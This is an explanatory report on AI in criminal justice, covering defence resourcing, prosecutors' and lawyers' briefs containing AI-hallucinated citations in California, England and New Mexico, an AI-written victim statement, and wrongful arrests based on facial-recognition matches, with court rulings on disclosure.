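The shortage of investigators is much harder to explain in this way. Police have usually investigated a case before a prosecutor receives it, and the prosecutor can ask them to do more. The defence has to start its own investigation from nothing, yet public defenders have roughly one investigator for every four lawyers, while prosecutors have about one for every two. Defence investigators concentrate on serious charges. One told Brink and colleagues that they were "always saying no" to misdemeanour lawyers, who almost never got help.

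Private lawyers whom the county pays by contract or by the case are often worse off, because most of them must ask a judge for money to hire an investigator. In Lake County they asked in only 2% of criminal cases over three years, and in Kings County in 7%. Some of the other cases may not have needed an investigator, but lawyers said judges often refused, including in a case that could have ended in a life sentence. Experts can be just as hard to get. One lawyer wanted to use psychiatrists more often but found that getting a court to appoint them took too long.

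National budget comparisons are old. Federal censuses for 2007 put spending at about $5.8 billion for state prosecutors' offices and $2.3 billion for public defender offices. The defender figure omits most court-appointed private lawyers, which exaggerates the gap. The prosecution figure omits the police and most crime laboratories, which do much of the prosecution's investigative and expert work, and this omission understates the gap. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *2025 Census of Prosecutors Offices* may update the prosecution figure. Until then, California's staffing figures are a better guide than the national totals, at least for that state.

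### Surveys of AI use by defenders and prosecutors

Princeton researchers interviewed 16 current or former public defenders and one investigator for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* between March 2025 and March 2026. Ten of the 17 had never used AI professionally. The researchers advertised widely and wrote to more than 150 lawyers, but few replied, and six of the participants were law professors. The interviews therefore do not show that defenders are less likely to use AI than Texas lawyers, 62% of whom use it.

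In the interviews, defenders mentioned cost, office rules, confidentiality and poor output as reasons they hold back from using AI. Lawyers outside criminal defence have similar worries. In the State Bar of Texas survey, ethical concerns were the most common reason for not using AI.

Axon's *2025 AI in justice trends report* (2025) draws on a larger group, nearly 400 prosecutors, public defenders and investigators, and says that three in four believe AI makes their work faster and easier. Axon sells AI products to this market, and the survey figure reflects respondents' beliefs rather than measured time savings. The figure also combines prosecution and defence, so it cannot show a gap between them. The National Association for Public Defense held a webinar on the survey that gave more attention to defenders' concerns about accuracy, bias and whether courts would admit the output.

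Evidence on prosecutors' use of AI consists mostly of examples. *AI & Prosecution*, a joint report by the Policing Project and Vanderbilt University, catalogues uses drawn from interviews and published work. In *Parity in Practice*, a white paper for criminal defence lawyers, Clark (2026) lists some of them, including transcription, translation, redaction, analysis of phone data and the search for patterns across cases. Clark argues that defenders risk falling behind. That is plausible where they face large prosecutors' offices, but a catalogue doesn't show how common each use is.

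Some prosecutors also say that they lack the means to use AI well. One from a small office in West Texas, writing in the National Law Review, asked for trustworthy tools and proper training. A speaker at a National Academies workshop, recorded in *Examining Prosecution* (2025), said that prosecutors' offices had historically lacked resources for data and research. A survey of randomly selected prosecutors and defenders, like Northwestern University's random-sample survey of federal judges, would give much firmer evidence.

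### The case for giving defenders money and AI

Clark proposes that defenders get comparable tools and learn to use them. The best argument for this is that defenders are shortest of time, and they spend much of it on material that software can search. Transcripts also save time because, as one public defender told the Princeton researchers, "I read a lot faster than I can hear." In the driver's case, the lawyer could upload both recordings, search the transcripts for "bag" and "mine", and listen to the few seconds around each match. The lawyer would not have to trust the transcripts, because the recordings are there to check them against.

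Sixteen of the 17 people in those interviews wanted AI to help them make sense of the evidence they receive. The president of the national association of criminal defence lawyers spoke of catching a contradiction in ten hours of recordings when the association announced Clark's paper (NACDL, 2026). Software can also look up every citation in a prosecutor's brief and flag those it cannot find. Counties could buy such tools much sooner than they could hire hundreds of lawyers.

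Several defence offices have tried such tools and like them. In Kentucky, public defenders reported that JusticeText, which transcribes recordings and makes them searchable, saved hours per case and helped them find contradictions in police statements. A Wisconsin defender used the same product to uncover police misconduct, including detectives' intentional destruction of evidence. Los Angeles County's public defender commissioned a system that is meant to cut manual data entry by up to 85%. New Jersey's office has an AI-searchable library of its past briefs, and Stammbach and Henderson report that the head of the office called it a significant time saver.

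None of these reports comes from a controlled trial. A useful trial would give all the lawyers the same recordings but only some of them the tool, plant known errors in the police reports, and count how many each group found. Saving time is a good sign, but lawyers may use the time saved on another client, and a quick search may miss errors that a slower viewing would have caught.

Confidentiality is a more immediate obstacle. Some prosecutors hand over sensitive evidence, such as bank records or warrants that name informants, only if the defence agrees not to put it into an AI system. Two lawyers told the Princeton researchers that protective orders with this condition rule out even AI transcription. Wexler proposes using protective orders instead of secrecy, but an order that gives a lawyer access to the evidence could also take away the only practical way of getting through it. Courts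 could solve this by allowing approved AI systems that keep the data inside the defence office.

The cost of these systems brings back the original inequality. Clark notes that many solo lawyers and underfunded defender offices cannot easily afford closed systems, let alone their own servers. One lawyer in the Princeton interviews, who takes public defence cases without belonging to a defender office, could not afford even an ordinary subscription to the legal database Westlaw and relied on a free database from the state bar. Giving AI only to established public defender offices would therefore miss some of the lawyers with the fewest resources.

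The tools also make mistakes. Stanford researchers who tested legal research products in 2024 found wrong information in more than 17% of answers from two of them and in more than 34% from Westlaw's. Newer versions may well do better. The more troublesome errors cite real decisions that do not support the point being made, and a simple search for the case will not expose them. Defence lawyers have been misled this way too. One filed a brief in the Illinois Supreme Court that misrepresented the law, and admitted at the hearing to using the chatbot Grok to learn about one of the main issues.

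Everyone in the Princeton interviews said a person must check the output. Some planned to use AI for a first pass and still watch the recordings themselves, which would improve the result but save much less time. One interviewee worried that lawyers under time pressure would accept the output without checking it. If so, the lawyers who most need the tools would also be the most likely to miss the tools' mistakes.

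Software cannot visit a crime scene, persuade a frightened witness to talk or sit with a client in jail, so it is a poor substitute for the missing investigators. Brink and colleagues recommend one investigator for every two lawyers, the ratio California's prosecutors have. Staffing on that scale takes time and a lot of money. New York estimated that meeting its workload standards would cost $250 million a year, and built up to that amount over five years. Washington's supreme court adopted caseload limits based on the 2023 study in June 2025, and gave defence systems up to ten years to comply.

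## Reported cases of prosecutors and police submitting AI errors

Because prosecutors in Nevada County, California, had been citing court decisions that did not exist, a defendant's lawyers raised the difficulty of checking citations in a petition. Daily Journal's *Prosecutor accused of AI hallucinations in habeas brief* quotes the petition, which says the county's public defender's office takes most of the criminal cases but has less than half the district attorney's budget. The lawyers added that neither the defenders nor the county's overburdened judges had the resources to look up every case in every brief.

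### Six briefs in Nevada County

Between August and November 2025, the prosecutors filed six briefs with false citations in four felony cases. The fullest account is *Petitioner's Reply in Support of Motion for Sanctions and Proposed Order* (Santina, White and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers for one of the defendants, Kyle Kjoller. It dates every filing and correction and quotes from emails, hearings and sworn statements. The lawyers were asking a court to punish the district attorney's office, so they give one side's view of the prosecutors' motives. The office has since accepted that all four cases were affected.

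A deputy district attorney filed the first brief on 8 August, opposing Kalen Turner's request to exclude evidence under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches. The brief attributed quotations to four decisions that did not contain them. The trial judge noticed and raised the matter in court 20 days after the filing. That day, the assistant district attorney, who is the office's second-in-command, asked to withdraw the brief. She later said the office had immediately warned its staff not to rely on AI and told them to check their earlier filings.

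One of those earlier filings was a brief of 13 August, written by another deputy, against Taylor McGrath, who had asked for treatment in place of prosecution. Kjoller's lawyers counted 12 cases and constitutional provisions cited in the brief and said only one was both real and accurately cited throughout. The office did not report it to the court.

Kjoller was in jail awaiting trial on firearms charges. In August, Civil Rights Corps, a non-profit helping the public defender, filed a habeas corpus petition, which asks a court to rule that a detention is unlawful. The deputy from the McGrath case answered it on 4 September, a week after the judge's warning in Turner, with a brief she verified under penalty of perjury. Three of the decisions she cited did not exist, and their reference numbers led to unrelated cases.

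Kjoller's lawyers pointed out the false citations within 13 days, faster than any other defence team in the four cases. Kjoller had both a public defender and an outside non-profit working on the same urgent petition, which few defendants have.

### Five months of denials

On 23 September the deputy told the Court of Appeal that the claim about fake cases was "untrue", because the citations "belong to real cases". She told one of Kjoller's lawyers that she had been reading several decisions in different browser tabs and had mixed up the names and numbers. According to Santina and colleagues, the assistant district attorney asked the public defender to withdraw a motion for sanctions (penalties for misconduct in the case) and suggested that filing it had been unethical. She has since called the conversation "inquisitive" and says she only mentioned the general rule that an unfounded motion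 for sanctions can itself lead to sanctions. After the Court of Appeal denied the motion, she warned the defence by email that similar motions "may warrant closer scrutiny".

Kjoller's lawyers petitioned the California Supreme Court on 30 October and, with the petition, reported the errors in the McGrath brief, which was then 78 days old. A week later the deputy told the trial judge in the McGrath case that she had typed a nonexistent case name herself, put quotation marks around words she meant to italicise, and copied one citation from another brief without checking it. Five months later the office had still not told the defence which brief she had copied from.

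District Attorney Jesse Wilson told a newspaper in November that AI had caused the errors in Turner but not those in Kjoller or McGrath. In a statement quoted by Government Technology, he said his office was "actively learning the fluid dynamics of AI-assisted legal work".

On 12 November the defence reported nearly identical errors in a brief against a fourth defendant, Alvin Mosley. The office filed amended briefs in McGrath and Mosley the next day, but both kept some of the false claims, including a citation to a decision for a standard of proof that does not appear in it. Four days later the assistant district attorney assured the court that the errors had been corrected. The defence showed in December that they had not been, and the office removed the remaining errors in January 2026.

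| Case | Original brief filed | Who found the errors | Days until found | Further days until fully corrected or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner | 8 August | Trial judge | 20 | 0 |
| McGrath | 13 August | Defence | 78 | 67 |
| Kjoller | 4 September | Defence | 13 | 163 |
| Mosley | 11 September | Defence | 62 | 64 |

The errors took an average of about six weeks to find and another ten and a half weeks to remove. In the three-check model, an error disappears once someone finds it, which is too optimistic here. Looking up a citation takes minutes, but the defence then needed the prosecutors to admit the problem or a court to make them do so.

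### The admission and the inquiry

The California Supreme Court took up the case in January 2026 and sent it back to the Court of Appeal. According to Horvitz & Levy, a California law firm, the order required the lower court to make the district attorney's office show why it should not face sanctions. The *Scholars Amicus Letter* (2025), from academics with research interests in prosecutors' conduct, wrongful convictions and generative AI, had urged the Supreme Court to intervene.

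The office replied on 27 February, admitting that the citations bore "all the markings" of AI hallucinations and asking to withdraw its brief in Kjoller's case, 163 days after his lawyers objected to it. It attributed the errors to two deputies over about four weeks. It said an audit of 18 months of briefs had found only "minor or non-substantive citation issues", but did not disclose how many briefs it had checked, how it had checked them or which ones had problems.

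Santina and colleagues report that, despite the invented decisions, the Court of Appeal ultimately agreed that Kjoller's detention was unlawful and ordered a new bail hearing. He was convicted on several firearms charges, according to Government Technology.

The deputy who wrote most of the briefs resigned in May 2026 and gave an account under oath in August. *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that she said the assistant district attorney had refused to let her immediately tell the court and the defence about the mistakes and apologise. She said the same supervisor had urged prosecutors to use AI without any policy or training. She was in her first job after law school and had used AI to edit documents without knowing that it could insert nonexistent cases. She still could not say which errors came from the software, which from her own drafting and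 which from the effects of poorly controlled diabetes.

She made this statement to avoid sanctions, and it conflicts with the office's claim that it warned staff against AI in August 2025. The office issued its written AI policy only on 10 November, which gives her account some support. If she is right about the apology, the person who signed the briefs was ready to correct them sooner, but her supervisor stopped her.

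Days after the declaration came to light, the Court of Appeal moved towards an inquiry. Johnson reports that it appointed a judge to consider sanctions. Civil Rights Corps' *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations* reports only that the court said it intended to appoint a referee to take evidence and find facts. A year after the Turner brief, no court had decided whether to punish anyone for it.

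### The Crown Prosecution Service

In England, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) opposed appeals against extradition by two people wanted in Romania to serve short prison sentences. One had sold fireworks without a licence, and the other's offences included smuggling cigarettes. In June 2025 the CPS filed a document that relied on two High Court decisions that do not exist, *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland*. A barrister working for the CPS cited them again in a second document nine days later. The judge who considered the papers in September did not notice the error, but she gave both people permission to appeal.

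The errors surfaced eight months after the first filing. According to the judgment on the appeals, *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania* (Sweeting, 2026), a junior barrister for the CPS could not find the two cases and told the CPS. On 2 February 2026 its barristers filed a new written argument that left the cases out without saying why. The defence lawyers, who could not find them either, raised the matter the next day. The state's own check caught the errors only just before the hearing, and the court learned of them from the defence.

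The CPS apologised within days. In a March letter, it told the court that AI was the likely source of the false citations and that the critical failing was that a lawyer had not checked the document. Managers had looked at 78 of the lawyer's other cases and found no similar problems. The letter also said, wrongly, that the CPS's barristers had missed the error until the defence raised it, and the CPS had to apologise for that mistake in June. Mr Justice Sweeting accepted the apology in July 2026 and dismissed both appeals. He found that the false citations had not affected the result because they came to light before the hearing.

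In *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, the defence could not have discovered the error for months because it did not have the prosecutor's written reasons. The claimant was a boy of 14 accused of an offence when he was 11. His solicitors asked the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) to review its decision to charge him. On 21 April 2026 a senior Crown prosecutor decided to continue the case, and her written reasons referred three times to a 2024 decision called *R v J*. The boy took the CPS to the High Court, and his claim was under way by 15 July, the date of *LYC -v- The Director of Public Prosecutions (anonymity order)* (MacDonald, 2026).

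The CPS disclosed the written reasons on 7 October, 169 days after the prosecutor recorded them and 13 days before the hearing. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), the boy's lawyers then found that *R v J* did not exist. By 15 October the prosecutor had signed a statement saying she had meant a real decision from 2009, *R v JTB*. The lawyers replied that *R v JTB* did not contain the principles she had attributed to *R v J*.

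The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but dismissed the boy's claim. Their judgment does not mention AI. Bot Mutiny, relying on the Guardian, reports that the invented case probably came from an AI summary produced by an internet search. The CPS confirmed only that the error arose from online legal research.

The defence could easily expose the invented decision once it had a copy of the reasons, but until then even a lawyer with unlimited time would have missed it. No court would normally have checked the reasons either, because they were an internal record and became evidence only because the boy challenged the decision they explained.

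### A victim's statement written to increase a sentence

In *R v Gibson*, a police officer got an improper statement from an AI system by asking for one, not through carelessness. Jerome Gibson had admitted causing grievous bodily harm, threatening someone with a blade and damaging property. Before his sentencing, the officer gave Microsoft's Copilot the transcript of the victim's interview and asked it for a victim personal statement, which tells the court how a crime affected the victim. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) quotes the officer's instructions. The officer wanted the text to meet the higher harm category in the sentencing guidelines, and gave the goal as "the highest sentence and the most tear-jerking" statement possible.

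The sentencing judge recognised the statement as rhetoric and used only two facts from it, both of which were in the interview. These were that Gibson had worn a balaclava and that the victim feared he meant to kill her. Gibson, sentenced to 44 months in prison, argued on appeal that the prosecution should not have relied on the statement. In September 2026 the Court of Appeal called the officer's conduct "deplorable" but found that it had not increased the sentence.

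A defence lawyer checking the statement against the interview for invented content could have confirmed every fact and still missed that an officer had asked Copilot for the emotional language. The important evidence was the officer's instructions to Copilot. The officer has left frontline duties and is under investigation over this and other cases, so Gibson's sentencing hearing may not be the only one involved.

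### When the defence makes the mistake

Defence lawyers also file invented content. A private lawyer in New Mexico took over the appeal of Oscar Renee Sandoval, who is serving a life sentence for murder, and asked ChatGPT to summarise a computer-generated transcript of the trial. The lawyer's brief included invented police testimony and witnesses who did not exist. In August 2026 the state supreme court ordered the lawyer to explain himself, and it held a hearing on 21 August. On 9 September it fined him $5,000, held him in contempt and said it would refer him for disciplinary investigation, according to *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

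That took less than three weeks from the hearing. In the Nevada County case, the Court of Appeal denied the first motion for sanctions, and the question of sanctions was still unresolved eleven months after Kjoller's lawyers first objected. The New Mexico brief was arguably worse, since it contained invented facts as well as invented law, and its author admitted using ChatGPT, which left less to investigate. Two cases from different states are not enough to show that courts are harder on defence lawyers than on prosecutors.

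A closer comparison is *United States v. Hayes*, in which a defence lawyer in a federal criminal case in California cited a nonexistent decision. He denied using AI and blamed hasty drafting, much as the Nevada County deputy did at first. The court fined him, reported him to the state bar and had its order sent to every judge in the district. Santina and colleagues cite the case to argue that the prosecutors deserve penalties at least as severe, which is hard to dispute on the facts they present.

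Much of the harm from an AI error falls on the accused, whichever side makes it. Prosecutors can lose their jobs or reputations over an error, but they do not risk more time in custody. Kjoller could have stayed in jail if the Court of Appeal had believed the false citations. Sandoval did nothing wrong in his appeal, but he now has to wait in prison while a new public defender learns his case. The court said that his first lawyer had shown "a lack of concern for his client".

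These errors also affect other people. The public defender's office in Nevada County and Kjoller's outside lawyers spent months establishing what the prosecutors had done, time they could have spent on other detained clients. In Gibson's case, the victim's account was presented to the court in language chosen to make a judge cry, and the judge set most of it aside.

### Remedies

A court can expect a lawyer to at least withdraw a false brief, but withdrawal is useful only if it is quick and complete. The Turner brief was withdrawn the same day the judge raised the problem. In McGrath and Mosley, the amended briefs appeared to fix the problem but still contained some of the false citations.

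Fines are more visible but vary widely. In the best-known example, a 2025 civil case, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief with more than 20 made-up quotations. In another civil case, a Los Angeles judge ordered a lawyer for the insurer State Farm to pay $999.99. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* notes that a sanction one cent higher would have had to be reported to the state bar. Many lawyers would worry far more about that report than about the money.

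English courts have threatened harsher sanctions than they have imposed. In June 2025 the High Court warned that lawyers who misuse AI could face contempt proceedings or referral to the police. In the extradition case, the court settled for an apology and a published account of what had happened. Rose (2026) notes in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the LYC judgment did not mention any further action against the prosecutor.

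A fine does not help the accused's case unless the court also orders the other side to pay the defence's costs. To get a new hearing or a lighter sentence, the accused must usually show that the error affected a decision. An Arizona appeal court recently threw out a manslaughter sentence because the judge had relied on an AI-generated video of the dead victim, which the court found unreliable. Bot Mutiny reports that the conviction stands. In Gibson's case, the sentencing judge had ignored the AI-written rhetoric, so the sentence stood as well. The distinction is sensible, but applying it requires knowing what influenced the judge, and many judges in busy courts give only brief reasons.

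Courts can also stop a trial before any decision depends on the material. *UK trial halts over witness’ AI use* (So, 2026) reports on a trial that was halted because the complainant had prepared for court with AI-generated documents. Stopping a trial avoids having to guess later whether such documents affected the verdict, but everyone involved waits longer for one.

### If the error changed nothing

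The judges in LYC had good reasons to let the decision stand. The boy's barrister accepted that the question was whether the principles credited to *R v J* were right in law, and that several of them were uncontroversial. The judges had already rejected her criticisms of the others, so a prosecutor who reconsidered the case without the invented judgment would have applied the same law. Sending it back would probably have meant more delay for the complainant and for a child whom police had arrested two and a half years earlier.

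A shorter sentence for Gibson would have rewarded him for something that did him no harm, and the officer's misconduct would have harmed his victim a second time. Judges can punish the people responsible separately. If every invented citation overturned a decision, lawyers would be encouraged to search for technical mistakes instead of arguing about guilt.

This is a persuasive reason not to change the result, but a less persuasive reason to do nothing else. Deciding whether to prosecute a child for something he allegedly did at 11 involves judgement as well as legal rules, so a lawful decision to prosecute was not necessarily inevitable. A recent ruling that seems to support prosecution could make a doubtful case look settled. The High Court found that the prosecutor had not applied the wrong law, which is different from finding that she would have made the same choice without *R v J*.

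Courts also rule only on errors that somebody found. In the extradition case, the false citations were harmless because lawyers on both sides looked them up before the hearing. They could have done real damage if the defender had only 52 minutes for each client. Mr Justice Sweeting wrote that such an error could have had "serious consequences" in a different case.

If prosecutors who are caught submitting errors usually face nothing worse than having to apologize, they have less reason to check their filings before signing them. The California Public Defenders Association supported sanctions in Kjoller, and its executive director told CalMatters that a false citation is especially serious when a prosecutor uses it to argue that someone should stay in custody.

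Courts could address most of these problems without freeing anyone. They could order the prosecution to pay for the hours the defence spent on the false citations, and require offices that audit themselves to share the results with the defence. Kjoller's lawyers asked for sworn statements, an independent fact-finder and sanctions that would include their costs. Those remedies would suit an error that took months of the defence's time but did not affect the outcome.

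### Why these cases give no error rate

Several people keep counts of AI errors in court. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases from 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. They include Gibson's case and commercial disputes. A list kept by the barrister Matthew Lee has 101 entries, some of them only suspected or disputed. The researcher Damien Charlotin has counted more than 130 California filings with AI-generated falsehoods, and CalMatters reports that judges have fined 19 of the people responsible.

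Prosecutors rarely appear on lists of AI errors. CalMatters describes the Nevada County cases as among the only known ones in the United States, and the CPS has two. Prosecutors may simply make fewer of these errors. They may also file in courts where fewer people check, and judges often trust them more than other lawyers. The lists don't show which of these explanations is right.

Any estimate of how many false briefs the Nevada County office filed depends on the share that gets caught. If the six known briefs are all that anyone has caught, and judges and defence lawyers together catch 70%, the office probably filed eight or nine. If they catch 10%, it filed about 60. Calculating a rate would also require the total number of briefs, which the office has not published. Lee told the Guardian that his own list might be the "tip of the iceberg", because many lower court decisions are never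 published.

The lists are also more likely to include errors that are easy to prove. A failed search proves that a cited decision was invented, and the court then has to explain the error in writing. A false admission in the police report on the imaginary driver might lead him to plead guilty without anyone writing a judgment. Even if his lawyer found the error, the prosecutor might quietly drop the charge.

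The CPS's review of one lawyer's work comes closest to measuring how often such errors occur, because it gives the number of cases checked. It found no similar problems in 78 cases, which is reassuring but compatible with a fairly high rate. If 3.5% of that lawyer's cases had contained such an error, a sample of 78 would still have had about a 6% chance of containing none. The review also covered only a lawyer whom managers already suspected, and the managers did the checking themselves.

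A better study would check every citation in a random sample of prosecution filings from one court and publish the number of filings checked and errors found. Software could do most of the first search cheaply. The Nevada County office says it has already reviewed 18 months of briefs, so it could publish a first estimate by releasing the list of what it checked and what it found.

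## Arrests and trials that rested on AI identification or analysis

Someone arrested because of a wrong face-recognition match may not know that police used the software, because the case file may mention only a witness who picked out a photograph. A false citation is easier to check, since anyone who reads it can look it up.

Robert Williams's arrest was the first such arrest to become public. Detroit police accused him in January 2020 of stealing watches. Software had wrongly matched his face with a picture from the shop's camera, and a photo line-up then seemed to confirm the match. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in a later Florida lawsuit. Detroit paid him $300,000 in 2024, as Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports.

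### From a list of faces to an eyewitness

The complaint describes how such a mistake happens. An operator uploads a picture of the unknown person (the probe image). The software turns the face into a numerical code, compares it with the codes of stored photographs and lists the closest ones, usually with a similarity score. A score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the two pictures show the same person. If the culprit is not in the database, every face on the list belongs to someone else. Police may set a low similarity threshold so that the list fills up anyway, according to a biometrics expert cited in *State v. Tybear Miles*, a New Jersey Supreme Court ruling (Fasciale, 2026).

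An officer then chooses one candidate and shows his photograph to a witness among "fillers", photographs of people known to be innocent. The officer picks fillers who resemble the candidate, whom the software picked for resembling the culprit. Even an innocent candidate will therefore usually look more like the culprit than any filler does, and an honest witness may well choose him. Police now seem to have two pieces of evidence, but both come from the same resemblance.

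A judge has no reason to ask about facial recognition software if the warrant application mentions only a witness. The ACLU's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* says that Maryland police hid their use of the software when they applied for a warrant against Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman who then spent six months in jail. The ACLU's Florida complaint reports 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches, and in more than half of them a witness picked the wrong person from a photo array.

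### Five months for Angela Lipps

In July 2025 police arrested Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a city she says she had never visited. According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar fraud, had run facial recognition software on the photographs in the suspects' fake IDs, and it pointed to Lipps. Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also run the surveillance pictures through the software. Fargo's police chief later said that the person carrying a fake ID need not be the person pictured on it. The software may have correctly identified the face on the IDs, in which case a more accurate program would not have prevented the arrest.

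Lipps's bank records showed purchases in Tennessee at the times of the frauds, but she spent almost four months in a Tennessee jail before North Dakota collected her, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026). FindLaw links the wait to her decision to contest extradition. An extradition hearing generally does not consider guilt, so the bank records were of little use there. KSJB and Reason report that detectives first interviewed her after her defence lawyer produced the records in North Dakota, and that she left jail a few days later, on Christmas Eve.

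She has sued for $10 million. In early December 2026, Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026) reported that the city wanted the case dismissed. The interim police chief told A&E that charges "may be re-filed" if further investigation supports them.

Other defendants also had to wait before their evidence helped them.

| Accused | Time in custody | What the defence had |
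|---|---|---|
| Randal Reid | Nearly a week | He had never been to Louisiana, where the warrant came from |
| Nijeer Parks | 10 days | He was miles from the crime, with an alibi police could verify |
| Jalil Richardson | 86 days | Time cards showing he was at work in another state |
| Angela Lipps | More than 5 months | Bank records from another state |
| Francisco Arteaga | Nearly 4 years | An alibi witness, who died before she or he could vouch for him |

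Richardson's time cards gave him about as strong an alibi as possible. Lancaster (2026), in *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*, reports that Richardson spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville, Florida, and lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. How long people stayed in jail seems to have depended less on how strong their alibi was than on how soon someone who could release them looked at it.

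Even a short jail stay can be expensive. Robert Dillon, the plaintiff in the ACLU's Florida case, spent one night in jail on a charge of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. He had to borrow money and pledge the title to his truck to get out. An investigator had phoned him eight months before the arrest, and he had denied everything. According to the complaint, police had also searched licence-plate records, which indicated that his vehicles were not in the area, but the officer left this out of the warrant application. Dillon did not know about the search, so he could not point to it. Another Florida arrest cost a father $45,000, according to *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026).

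### Leads and proof

Police generally agree that a match is a lead and not proof. Jacksonville's sheriff, whose office ran the search on Dillon, said that if anyone offered him a match as probable cause, he would probably throw them out of his office. The training materials for the Florida system call it "an investigative tool only". In the trade press article *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) likewise blames police who treat candidates as probable cause instead of investigating them.

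This is a reasonable defence of the technology. Anonymous callers also name the wrong people, and nobody proposes that police ignore their tips. Some investigators do treat a match as a tip. West Fargo's detectives had the same lead to Lipps as Fargo's but sent no charges to the prosecutor because they did not have enough evidence. In Arteaga's case, an investigator at a New Jersey state police centre found no match for a robber's picture and asked for a better image.

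In both cases, though, one department's caution did not protect the suspect, because other officers were less careful. Fargo's detectives pursued Lipps, and the detectives in the robbery case sent their footage to the New York City police, who found Arteaga.

Written policies have not prevented this either. At the time of Dillon's arrest, Jacksonville Beach's policy called matches "strictly investigative leads", but according to the complaint, the policy did not specify what other evidence an officer needed before seeking a warrant. Two witnesses picked Dillon's photograph, but the complaint says the array used to support the warrant application was shown to someone who had not seen the crime.

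A detective in Florence, Kentucky, allegedly relied on face recognition alone to identify Alain Vizcay Osorio as a cheque fraudster. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit, holding that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge was ruling on allegations and has not yet heard the evidence. Officers could try to satisfy this rule by showing a witness a photo array, though Detroit and Indiana prohibit arrests that rest only on a match and a line-up.

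Useful corroboration comes from evidence such as bank, phone or work records, not from a stranger's view of the same face. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) lists five temporary requirements that Fargo issued after the Lipps case. They cover who may request a search, who approves it, which systems officers may use and how commanders track requests, but not what else an officer needs before an arrest.

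### Pickett, Arteaga and Miles

A defendant without an alibi may have to challenge the software, and three New Jersey cases show how far the courts will help. In the first, prosecutors accused Corey Pickett of firing into a crowd with another man, killing one person and injuring a ten-year-old girl. The DNA on two guns and a ski mask was unsuitable for traditional analysis, but the DNA-mixture program TrueAllele linked Pickett to one gun and the mask, the Associated Press (2021) reported. The trial judge refused his lawyers' request for the source code, which the manufacturer calls a trade secret.

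In February 2021 an appeal court ruled that an independent expert could examine the code before the hearing on whether to admit the results. Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic's *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021) supported that outcome. Under the court's test, whoever wants to keep such information secret must first show good cause, and the defendant must then show a "particularized need" for it. Judges consider expert support for the request, how specific it is and whether a protective order could guard the company's secrets.

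Prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information. TrueAllele had also been through more than 25 admissibility cases elsewhere, according to Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*. That record is some evidence that the program is reliable, but it is weaker evidence if later courts relied on earlier rulings without an independent examination of the code. The 2021 decision settled who could examine the program and did not find it unreliable.

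Arteaga's case extended this test to face recognition. In November 2019 a gunman robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey. New York City police returned Arteaga's mugshot as a "possible match", and two employees picked him from a photo array, although one had not been at the shop during the robbery. New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops' use* (2024) reports that Arteaga's lawyer asked for 13 items, including the software's name, its error rates, the edited probe images and the list of other candidates. The trial judge refused the request in May 2022, and an appeal court reversed that decision in June 2023.

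Prosecutors then said they could not supply the details, largely because the match came from another state. But the appeal court knew that when it ordered disclosure, and Fasciale notes that the prosecution had never told it the material would be unobtainable. After nearly four years in jail, Arteaga pleaded guilty so that he could go home to his children, and he left custody in November 2023. Nobody has established whether the match was right, and his plea does not settle the question.

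The ruling helped others. One prisoner hugged Arteaga in a courthouse cell and said he was going home because of it. But the head of the public defender's forensic unit said in 2024 that lawyers were still not getting the material, and that prosecutors told them to subpoena it themselves.

New Jersey's highest court narrowed the rule in June 2026. Police investigating a murder had searched with an Instagram photograph of a man an informant knew as "Fat Daddy", and an officer reported a "positive match" for Tybear Miles. The search results, which the defence received only after a court order, were less clear. Miles ranked eighth in one list of ten, while five pictures of him filled the top five places in another. The state police had no record of any request in the case.

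The court held that the prosecution must identify the software, its known error rates and its operator, and hand over the probe image, any edits and the results. It refused to make disclosure of all 13 items automatic, and said Miles would have to show a particular need for the source code. This seems sensible for most cases, since a lawyer can learn more from seven better-ranked faces than from reading code. Miles's lawyer did not know whether the code would help. But Arteaga had shown his need through a detailed expert declaration, and a defendant who cannot pay an expert will find it hard to do the same.

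Prosecutors argued in Miles that they had to disclose less because the software was an investigative tool they would not use at trial. They could make the same argument about AI summaries of jail calls, phones or video. If a summary leads a detective to one call among hundreds, jurors may hear only the recording of that call. The defence can check that recording, but it would need the other calls, and probably the summaries too, to find out whether the software missed something that helped the accused.

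### Cybercheck

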